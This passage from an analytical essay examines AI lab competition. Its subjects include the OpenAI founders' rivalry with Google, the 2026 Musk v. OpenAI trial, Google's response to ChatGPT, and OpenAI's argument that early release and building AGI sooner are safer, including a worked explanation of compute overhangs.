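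Brockman testified that OpenAI's yearly spending on computing had grown from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. No charity could easily raise that much. The counterweight is supposed to be better than the leading lab because it is free of commercial pressure, but it can only stay near the leader by taking on investors. Altman's first email did not address this weakness in the argument. Karpathy had warned that investors might push "in the wrong directions".

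### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders saw that their lab could make a race worse. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Three months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a soon-to-be-released statement of the lab's principles. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. Under the draft, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

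OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The parties would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". In its March 2019 announcement of the for-profit arm, OpenAI made this commitment more concrete, saying it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

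In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind less about a rival's success, so a believable promise to help the leader would reduce risk-taking. But the draft let OpenAI judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI. Google was the rival most likely to get close, and OpenAI's founders had started it because they did not trust Google. The draft also committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

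OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. The released emails contain no such case, and in 2026 the company was still defending its structure as a way to keep up with DeepMind. OpenAI has not necessarily broken its promise, since it could say that no rival had met the conditions. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Charter draft named no one outside the company who could decide whether the conditions had been met.

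### Musk starts again

Musk later used the argument for a counterweight to Google as a reason to develop AI outside OpenAI. When he left OpenAI's board in February 2018, he told the staff that Tesla would speed up its own AI work, according to testimony from Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher and now its chief futurist. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. He feared that another company might reach AGI first and misuse it.

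Members of OpenAI's safety staff asked Musk what would happen if he set off a race. Achiam called Musk's plan "reckless", and Musk called him a jackass, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Achiam was testifying on behalf of his employer, but his account fits the emails in which Musk concluded that only Tesla could hope to challenge Google.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, around the time he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of giant AI models. An email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that by May 15 of that year he was telling staff at Twitter, which he had bought, that GPU purchases were "necessary" and that xAI should pay for them. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signers,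 according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

Musk could sign the letter and start the company without contradicting himself. Someone may prefer that everyone stop and still want to race if nobody else stops, as in both of the two-lab games described earlier. However, a pause would have given a new lab time to catch up, so Musk's signature is poor evidence that he was willing to give anything up.

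### What the trial added

The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk said he had chosen a nonprofit "for the public good" when he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company. Savitt told jurors that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described Savitt's cross-examination as implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made a similar point outside the jury's hearing, saying that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

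Altman testified that Musk at first wanted 90% of the equity in a for-profit OpenAI and always insisted on a majority (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial*, 2026). He also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

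Musk's side had its own evidence of mixed motives. In 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He testified that the mission had always been his main goal. The journal entry and the 2017 emails deserve more weight than anyone's testimony, because their writers were not trying to persuade a jury. They suggest that fear of Google, ambition and money were all motives early on, though nobody can now determine how much each one mattered.

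On May 18 the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk announced that he would appeal.

### More racers or one winner

Critics of the counterweight argument can point out that it always justifies one more lab. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use it, and almost every founder believes that his or her own lab would be the responsible one. Altman and Musk used it against Google, and Musk later used it against OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in part because they wanted a more safety-minded lab. Each new lab needs chips, researchers and impressive results to have influence, and each gives the others another rival. In most of the race models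 described earlier, adding a competitor shortens the time available for safety work or makes the developers more reckless.

Those models mostly measure accident risk, but the founders also feared what a company might do with AI that worked perfectly. A single leading company that answered to nobody could use it to take power or impose its own values. When several labs exist, governments and customers have alternatives, and researchers who object to one employer can join another. Brockman gave a version of this defence in answers he drafted for a magazine in March 2016, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

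The two sides would have to compare how much a second lab reduces the risk of abused power with how much it raises the risk of an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google alone would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident and, if it avoided one, a 30% chance of abusing its power. The total chance of a bad outcome is 10% + (90% × 30%) = 37%. Now a second lab enters, which cuts the chance of abuse to 10% but makes both labs hurry. The total falls to 28% if the accident risk rises to 20%, but it grows to 46% if the accident risk rises to 40%. The second lab reduces the total only if the accident risk stays below 30%.

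The benefit in this example depends on the labs staying roughly level. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as a paid expert for Musk, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. If he is right about the lead, a second lab changes who is likely to win but doesn't prevent a single winner, and much of Brockman's defence fails. The rest depends on the hope that the newcomer is the better winner, which the founders had come to doubt by 2017.

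Google had more competition in AI than Musk's testimony implies. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. Google would have had a large competitor even without OpenAI, and OpenAI did not yet have a product that Google had to respond to. This makes it harder to credit OpenAI with preventing a monopoly in those years or to blame it for starting a race.

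## ChatGPT and Google's response

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could explain ideas, write essays and produce computer code. Millions of people were soon using it. Google's search business depends on people bringing it their questions, which they could now take to OpenAI instead. Within five months, Google had responded by announcing its own chatbot, speeding up its product reviews and merging its two AI labs.

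The evidence that one lab changed what another did is unusually good in this case, because some of it comes from Google's internal plans at the time. Most of it concerns when Google released products and how much risk it accepted in doing so. There is much less evidence that Google's research went faster.

### From ChatGPT to Google DeepMind

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
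| December 2022 | Google goes on "code red" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a $10 billion deal with OpenAI |
| February 6, 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard, and gives it to testers |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft launches a version of its search engine, Bing, that uses OpenAI's technology |
| February 8, 2023 | Alphabet, Google's parent company, loses about $100 billion in market value after an error by Bard |
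| March 21, 2023 | Google starts letting the public use Bard |
| April 20, 2023 | Google announces the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain |

The New York Times reported in January 2023, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted, that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, had declared a "code red" that upended existing plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings in December 2022 and approved plans to add chatbot features to the search engine.

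Pichai later denied issuing a "code red" in a March 2023 interview, according to Search Engine Journal, but said other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. He also confirmed that he was pressing his teams to move urgently.

When Google announced Bard, its promotional material included an answer in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The error wiped more than $100 billion off Alphabet's value, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). Prakash (2023) reported in *Google's Cloud CEO hits back at A.I. competitors* that some Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". In leaked audio from a staff meeting that month, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that this was "the very first minute of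 a new game".

### What Google already had

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out. LaMDA had become famous when a Google engineer decided that it was sentient, and Google had let a small number of people try it. Google also designed its own AI chips and employed two of the strongest research teams in the field. In a 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram (transcribed by Cockatoo), Demis Hassabis said that the other leading labs had "fairly equivalent systems" when ChatGPT came out.

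Google had chosen not to release its chatbot to the general public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether this had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur magazine. He added that Google did want to use such models in real products.

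Hassabis gave Abram a less flattering reason, which was that people who build a system know its flaws so well that they can fail to see how useful others would find it. ChatGPT made things up, but people still wanted to use it to summarise documents and brainstorm.

OpenAI also had the main components of ChatGPT well before the launch. In January 2023 Sam Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos that outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI made ChatGPT. He had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. OpenAI kept encouraging them to, he said, but "people wouldn't quite do it", so OpenAI built one itself.

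Altman's account makes the launch sound almost accidental, which is convenient for OpenAI because others accuse it of starting a race. But the account also makes it harder to argue that someone else would have launched a similar chatbot at about the same time, since developers had ten months to do so and didn't. OpenAI's rules may have been part of the reason, because they had long kept developers from offering most kinds of open-ended chatbot.

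Google learned from ChatGPT's release that the public would embrace a chatbot with obvious faults, and that a small company could release one without ruining its reputation. The release gave Google little new information about how to build a language model.

### What Google changed

According to slides that The New York Times reviewed, a council of senior Google executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to discuss the company's AI projects. By January, Google had plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. ChatGPT's effect was probably smaller than that number implies. The list included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and the third version of AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes. Google expected to show several products in May, so it had probably begun work on many of them before ChatGPT's release.

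The changes to Google's safety reviews are better evidence. The slides described a process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether products are fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. Teams developing AI would be able to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The company prioritized accuracy and safety for the chatbot version of search but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to reduce problems such as hate speech and misinformation without necessarily preventing them.

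Altman objected on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and called the change a disappointing "six-week development". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. He did not mention that Google was reacting to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT.

The slides describe Google's plans but do not show that it skipped any particular test. They list copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Google was preparing to tolerate more of the ordinary harms of a consumer product, which is different from accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. Google spokesperson Lily Lin said at the time that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

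Even so, the timing fits the results of the race experiment described earlier. Google loosened its standards within two months of a rival's launch, even though nobody had discovered in that time that chatbots were safer than Google had thought.

Google was more cautious in launching Bard than in announcing it. It launched Bard on a small version of LaMDA and held back a stronger model, PaLM. In The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), Pichai said that Google had put "a souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars. He said Google did this because it wanted to see how people used Bard before improving it. The Decoder pointed out that a smaller model is also cheaper to run for a very large number of users.

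Pichai described feeling "whiplash" as some people urged Google to take bigger risks and others urged it to slow down. He said the message of that month's open letter calling for a pause, which Musk had signed, was "worth being out there", but he would not commit to slowing Google's work.

The merger probably did more than any other change to speed up Google's research. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and of the Gemini models. Two teams that had run separate projects could now pool their researchers and chips. But Google might have merged them eventually anyway, since training frontier models was becoming too expensive for one company to do twice. The merger also took time to produce results. Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, and users ridiculed some of its inaccurate images and text.

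Competition can also slow the spread of research. In January 2026, Hassabis said Google could no longer share some of its work as openly because of "so much commercial pressure", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. If ChatGPT led Google to work faster but publish less, it may also have slowed labs that would have used Google's methods.

### "We made them dance"

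Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took credit for making Google race. After the Bing launch, he told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He said that would be "a great day", according to Business Insider.

Microsoft had little to lose from a fight over search. Google had about 93% of the market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to figures Bove cited. If chatbots made search less profitable for everyone, Google would bear nearly all the loss. An analyst at the investment firm ARK thought Microsoft wanted to lower Google's profit margins in search and discourage Alphabet from running its cloud business at a loss.

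The dates don't support a strong version of Nadella's boast. Google had declared a code red about seven weeks before the Bing launch, and it announced Bard the day before. At most, the new Bing affected when Google announced Bard and how hastily it did so. The press had already reported in January that Microsoft was working on a chatbot for Bing, so Google had reason to announce first. But Microsoft shares some responsibility for ChatGPT. It had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and OpenAI could hardly have trained its models without money on that scale.

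Nadella was talking about competition in search, which he evidently saw as good for customers. He did not say that it would make more dangerous systems arrive sooner. His remark is an unusually frank admission that a company meant to make a competitor move faster, but it does not establish whether the company succeeded.

### How much sooner the chatbot came

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on October 16, 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have released its own chatbot "a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He credited OpenAI with going first. He said Google's version "still had a lot of issues" in late 2022 and that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk.

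If "a few months" means three to six months after ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched its chatbot between the end of February and the end of May 2023. If no one else had launched one before then, OpenAI brought the first mass-market chatbot forward by three to six months.

The effect on Google's own launch is smaller. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, so on this reading ChatGPT brought the launch forward by ten weeks at most. At the other end of the range, ChatGPT delayed the launch by three weeks, which is hard to believe because Google had reorganised its plans to catch up. Either Google's own schedule was closer to six months than to three, or the code red did very little to speed up Bard.

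Pichai might also be wrong about what Google would have done. He was speaking nearly three years later, and he had a reason to suggest that his company had been only slightly behind. Dean's remark about wanting to put such models into real products supports Pichai's claim. Hassabis's account counts against it, because if Google did not realise how popular a flawed chatbot would be, it had little reason to rush to release one. Pichai himself said that Google faced more reputational risk than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, and that risk would still have existed a few months later.

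Even if Pichai is right about the product, his estimate of a "few months" is little help in working out how much sooner later, more capable systems arrived. That depends on whether a Google launch would have had the same effect as ChatGPT's, and his estimate could be right either way. If Google had released a chatbot in April 2023 that caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, investors and rival labs would have reacted about five months later than they did, and later systems would have been delayed by five months at most. If Google had instead released a cautious product that month and few people had noticed it, the rush of money might not have started until another company set it off a year or more later.

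Research also runs on a different schedule from product releases. Google announced PaLM, the model it later used in Bard, in April 2022, well before ChatGPT was released. Releasing a chatbot sooner would not speed up Google's next model unless the company also took steps such as buying more chips or combining its labs.

### Capital spending before and after

If ChatGPT sped up research across the industry, part of the effect should appear in what large technology companies spent on data centres and chips. Their annual reports give these figures for capital spending, in billions of dollars:

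| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 25 | 31 | 32 | 53 |
| Meta | 19 | 32 | 28 | 39 |
| Microsoft (years ending in June) | 21 | 24 | 28 | 44 |
| Total | 65 | 87 | 88 | 136 |

The total rose by about a third in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. It hardly changed in 2023, the first full year after the launch, and Meta's spending fell. In 2024 the total rose by more than half.

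The delay does not rule out an effect. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, and Nvidia could not make enough AI chips in 2023 to meet demand. Companies can also shift money from ordinary servers to AI chips without spending more in total. Google seems to have begun by shifting resources in this way. Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts in the same month that the press reported its code red plans.

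Spending kept rising after that. In February 2025 Alphabet said it expected to invest $75 billion that year, mostly in servers, data centres and networking, while analysts had expected $58 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Those forecasts already took two years of chatbot competition into account, so the $17 billion difference doesn't show what Alphabet would have spent if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

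Many other things happened between the launch and the jump in spending. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Businesses began renting more computing power from Microsoft and Google, and each company watched the others build. The data centres also serve YouTube, Instagram and ordinary cloud customers, so not all of the money went to frontier AI. A company's internal budget from November 2022 would be a much better baseline than its spending the year before, but none of the three has published one.

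ChatGPT very likely increased investment in AI, but the spending figures don't show by how much. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI is the easiest spending to connect with ChatGPT, since it came less than two months after the launch. But Microsoft had already been OpenAI's main backer for more than three years, and deals of that size can take months to negotiate.

### What Hassabis would have preferred

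Hassabis was uneasy about the pace of AI a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME. Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

In 2025 he told The Guardian that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He suggested they might have cured cancer. Abram read the remark back to him in their 2026 interview and asked what the world had gained and lost. He said that ideally the best scientists would have built AGI together and checked each step, as physicists do at CERN, the international particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He said this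 might have taken a decade or two longer, but specialised systems could have delivered new medicines and materials in the meantime.

He also listed benefits of the way things turned out. Progress is faster, the public can use AI that is only three to six months behind what the labs have, and people can get used to the technology gradually. Developers also learn things from millions of users that their own testing would miss, which resembles OpenAI's case for releasing its models early. He contrasted these benefits with the "ferocious commercial pressure race" that every lab is now caught up in.

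When Hassabis spoke of ten or twenty years, he was comparing the present with a world in which scientists cooperate and nobody competes to sell the results. Removing ChatGPT from history would not have created that world, so the figure is not an estimate of how much OpenAI sped up AI. At Stanford, he explained that language was much easier for AI to learn than he had expected, according to a transcript that McDowell (2026) published. This meant that companies could turn money and engineering into a valuable product, and some company was likely to do so. He also estimated there that a slower path would mean a delay of perhaps ten years.

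He told the Stanford audience that the labs were in a "prisoners' dilemma", because a lab that takes longer to make its system safer gives an advantage to one that simply releases its own. He wanted governments to help change this with rules that can adapt quickly. His answer in January to the question about a pause had sounded more like a stag hunt. The two answers are compatible if he thinks he would hold back but doubts that all his rivals would.

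Also in January, at Davos, he was more positive about competition. He again called it "ferocious", but said commercial pressure was "actually driving the right type of behavior", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*. Business customers were demanding stronger guarantees about safety, security and the handling of sensitive data, and he thought meeting those demands could be a "training run" for managing the much greater risks of AI that acts on its own.

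Hassabis's argument is plausible for harms that customers can see and would suffer themselves. A bank won't keep using a model that leaks its clients' records. But it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and it may not be able to tell which lab offers better protection. The argument is therefore stronger for data security than for the dangers that worried Hassabis in 2022.

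Alphabet's share price fell sharply after Bard's mistake. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that Wall Street was worried about Google's AI efforts and its ability to defend its search business. A company whose shares fall because investors fear it is losing to competitors has reason to check its next demonstration more carefully, but also to move faster.

Hassabis is himself trying to win the race he describes. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* that critics have long accused him of being so consumed with winning that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby also found that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once tried to take DeepMind out of Google, with a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman, but failed after three years of negotiations. Because Google is profitable, Hassabis now faces less pressure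 than OpenAI to make money quickly, and he said at Davos that his team did not need to make "knee-jerk decisions" about advertising.

### "Decoding Intentions"

Much of the criticism of ChatGPT's release came from outside OpenAI, but Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, also criticized it in October 2023. Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. With two others, she wrote CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI.

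The paper's central idea is the costly signal, which CSET defines as a statement or action that would lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if they backed down. A company's promise to be careful is more believable if breaking or keeping it would involve a loss that an insincere company would not accept. Toner and her co-authors focused mostly on rivalry between countries, where a misread intention could lead to a crisis, but they also applied the idea to AI labs.

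They contrasted ChatGPT with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. They wrote that by waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". They classed the delay as an "installment cost", meaning a continuing loss that the sender of a signal cannot later recover. While Anthropic waited, it gave up users and attention that went to OpenAI.

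Google's Green Lane is the sort of behaviour they had in mind, and its timing supports their argument. The comparison with Anthropic is less convincing, because a signal has to reach the people it is meant to reassure, and few people outside the industry had heard of Claude in 2022. Holding Claude back may have kept Anthropic from adding to the pressure on Google, but it did not stop Google from speeding up once OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

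Altman was angry about the paper. According to press reports that November, he complained to Toner that it criticised OpenAI's approach to safety while praising a competitor's, and he told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic study of how others interpret what companies do. Both had a point, since a director who publicly compares her company unfavourably with a rival can damage it, but OpenAI's directors also had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, which a race that weakened safety would threaten.

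On November 17, 2023, the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. In 2024, she said he had lied to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the dismissal concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development, had led to it.

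The dispute over the paper helps explain why labs seldom discuss in public whether their releases make competitors less careful. Toner had made a hedged remark in a long policy paper, and Altman treated it as harmful to the company. The dispute does not show whether ChatGPT made Google less careful, and the paper alone did not cause Altman's dismissal.

### OpenAI's own code red

Three years after ChatGPT put pressure on Google, Google put pressure on OpenAI with Gemini 3, which it released on November 18, 2025, to very good reviews. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had used ChatGPT every day for three years, but after two hours with Gemini 3 he announced that he was "not going back" (Smith, 2025). Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

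According to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Altman told OpenAI's employees on December 1 that he was declaring a code red. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. OpenAI would put more resources into improving the chatbot and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising. He also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's internal tests.

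The new model must have been close to completion by then, since OpenAI had already tested it against Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, only 23 days after Gemini 3, whereas Google took 111 days after ChatGPT's release to open Bard to the public. The code red could have affected GPT-5.2's release date and final adjustments, but it came too late to prompt OpenAI to develop the model.

Competition from Google led OpenAI to put its product ahead of a new source of income, advertising, but only for a month or two. By mid-January 2026 OpenAI had announced that it would begin testing ads in the United States within weeks, and Hassabis said he was "a little bit surprised" that it had moved so fast. OpenAI was losing large sums of money and still needed to raise more, so it could not put off the income from ads for long.

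Altman's memo, as reported, contains no sign that OpenAI shortened its safety testing, as Google had planned to do in January 2023. However, reporters saw only parts of the memo, and releasing a model early may leave less time for testing even if nobody orders a cut.

A week after declaring the code red, Altman said on *The Tonight Show* that he was worried about "the rate of change that's happening in the world right now". He said people needed time to adapt to AI, and "you could imagine us getting that wrong" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same week.

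## OpenAI's argument that early release is safer

Altman had long defended releasing AI early by arguing that people needed time to adapt to it, a point he repeated on television. He set out the argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that an early start could make the world safer, which went further than the usual defence that the field would move just as fast without any one lab.

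### Releasing early and building early

The essay's best-known claim is that OpenAI should release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that both society and the company can learn from their use, an approach known as iterative deployment. Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to see what AI does well and badly, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI would also find its mistakes in weaker models and avoid situations where it had only "one shot to get it right". Altman was confident that this would work, and told TIME that May, "Society is capable of adapting."

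Altman also wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest path was for AGI to come soon and for its "takeoff", the rise from the first AGI to much stronger systems, to be slow. He made this claim in a footnote to the essay, which readers discussed on LessWrong in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. The footnote compares early and late AGI, each with a slow or fast takeoff. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier, and it would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could make the takeoff sudden. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

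Evidence that early release is safer does not support building AGI sooner, because a lab could develop models slowly and still release each one promptly. That would let the public adapt without bringing AGI any closer. Altman needed the arguments about coordination and overhang to justify building sooner.

He also said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the downsides of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, and he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of those downsides. He expected that AGI developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, and thought the most advanced ones might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

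### How a compute overhang works

The overhang argument runs as follows:

1. Training with more computing power generally produces a more capable model.
2. If labs stop training larger models, chipmakers can still make better chips and more of them.
3. When training resumes, a lab can use all the extra computing power at once.
4. Its next model skips the intermediate levels of capability that researchers and the public would otherwise have had time to study.

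Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run today uses 1 unit of computing power and the amount available doubles every year. Without a pause, labs train models with 2, 4 and 8 units in years 1, 2 and 3. If they instead pause until year 3 while chip supply grows as before, the next model they train uses 8 units. It arrives in the same year as it would have without the pause, but nobody has seen a 2-unit or 4-unit model first.

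The result changes if chip supply grows more slowly during the pause and returns to doubling every year afterwards:

| Computing power during the pause | Available when training resumes | Year of the 8-unit model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 8 units | 3 |
| Doubles every two years | 2.8 units | 4.5 |
| Does not grow | 1 unit | 6 |

If computing power doubles every d years during a pause of T years, the jump is 2^(T/d) and the delay is T − T/d years. The pause produces an eightfold jump and no delay in the top row, and a three-year delay and no jump in the bottom row.

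The top row is hard to believe for a long pause, because demand from the labs is one of the main reasons chip supply grows so fast. Companies would order fewer chips if they knew they could not train larger models for three years, though labs would still need some to run the models they already sell.

A short pause would hardly affect orders, because companies plan data centres years ahead, but it would not create much of an overhang either. Even with supply doubling every year, a six-month pause would allow a jump of about 41%, and a two-week pause a jump of less than 3%. A large jump would require a long pause during which buyers kept buying chips.

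Better training methods could add to the jump. If researchers kept working during the three years and halved the computing power needed for a given result every 18 months, each unit would do four times as much by the end. The jump would then be 32-fold in the top row and fourfold even in the bottom row. But governments could restore the missing models by making labs restart in steps, with 2 units, then 4, then 8. Someone would have to enforce those steps while every lab had spare chips and a reason to skip ahead.

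One reader on LessWrong thought Altman had the relationship between early AGI and overhang backwards. In early 2023 labs were using far less computing power than they could have bought. If someone had discovered how to build AGI then, companies could have scaled it up enormously within a few years, and takeoff would have been fast. Another reader replied that Altman was instead describing a ten-year delay, after which chips might be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

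Both effects are possible, so an early start does not guarantee a slow takeoff. Later spending suggests the first reader was right about how much room there was to grow. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) put OpenAI's expected computing bill for 2026 at $50 billion, more than 16 times what Microsoft had invested in the company between 2019 and the launch of ChatGPT.

### The case against an early start

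In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's production of chips. This seems inconsistent with a worry about unused computing power, since more chips could add to it. A commenter on LessWrong took the fundraising as a sign that the overhang argument was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway.

The best reply is that an overhang consists of *unused* computing power. A lab that trains on new chips as soon as they arrive doesn't build one up, however many it buys. But labs use many of their chips to serve customers. If a lab trains its largest model on a tenth of its chips, it could in principle make the next run ten times larger by cutting off its customers. Building more data centres enlarges this reserve. The reply also holds only if the lab keeps training. If it has to stop for safety reasons, every chip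 that arrives during the pause adds to the overhang.

Early releases also draw in competitors, as ChatGPT did with Google. Another LessWrong commenter accepted that an early AGI might make coordination easier, but only if labs were seriously trying to coordinate. The commenter thought ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made coordination harder.

In the system card, a safety document released with GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI said that concern about speeding up the field was one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch. It had also asked expert forecasters how to limit this effect, and they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would each help.

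A defender can answer that a public release alerts governments as well as rivals. TIME noted that within months of ChatGPT's launch, the American and British governments had announced major AI initiatives and the G7 group of wealthy democracies had planned to coordinate on safeguards. Labs racing in secret might have escaped this attention. This is a good argument that release raises awareness, but a weaker one that it helps labs coordinate. Google opened a rival chatbot to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, when governments were still mostly making plans.

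Amodei's comparison with experiments on bacteria suggests that time spent with early models may also teach researchers little about dangerous ones. Altman partly answers this in his essay by saying that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Governments and the public also need years to adapt, and they can begin with chatbots that aren't very dangerous.

Altman's plan could still make sense, however, if safety work is more valuable when done later. Suppose a month of safety work close to dangerous capability is worth three months of earlier work. Bringing AGI forward by a year then helps only if it adds more than four months of that later work. Those months could come from a smaller overhang, which is uncertain, or from labs choosing to slow down. The case for an early start therefore depends heavily on whether labs will slow down later, when their products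 are worth the most.

Critics doubted that OpenAI would follow through. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the company to an oil producer that does not regret its past drilling or plan to stop, but promises to handle climate change very well at some unspecified later date. The post argued that even an honest company in that position might wait for a final, apocalyptic proof of danger that never comes.

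### Data centres and testing times

For the next three years OpenAI mostly sped up. In August 2025 Altman predicted that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). By that autumn it had announced projects with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung, Oracle and others (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). On the podcast Invest Like the Best in 2026, Altman discussed a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, every week.

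These plans make commercial sense for a company with hundreds of millions of users. They are harder to reconcile with a fear of overhangs, because they would give OpenAI a huge reserve of chips that it could switch to training.

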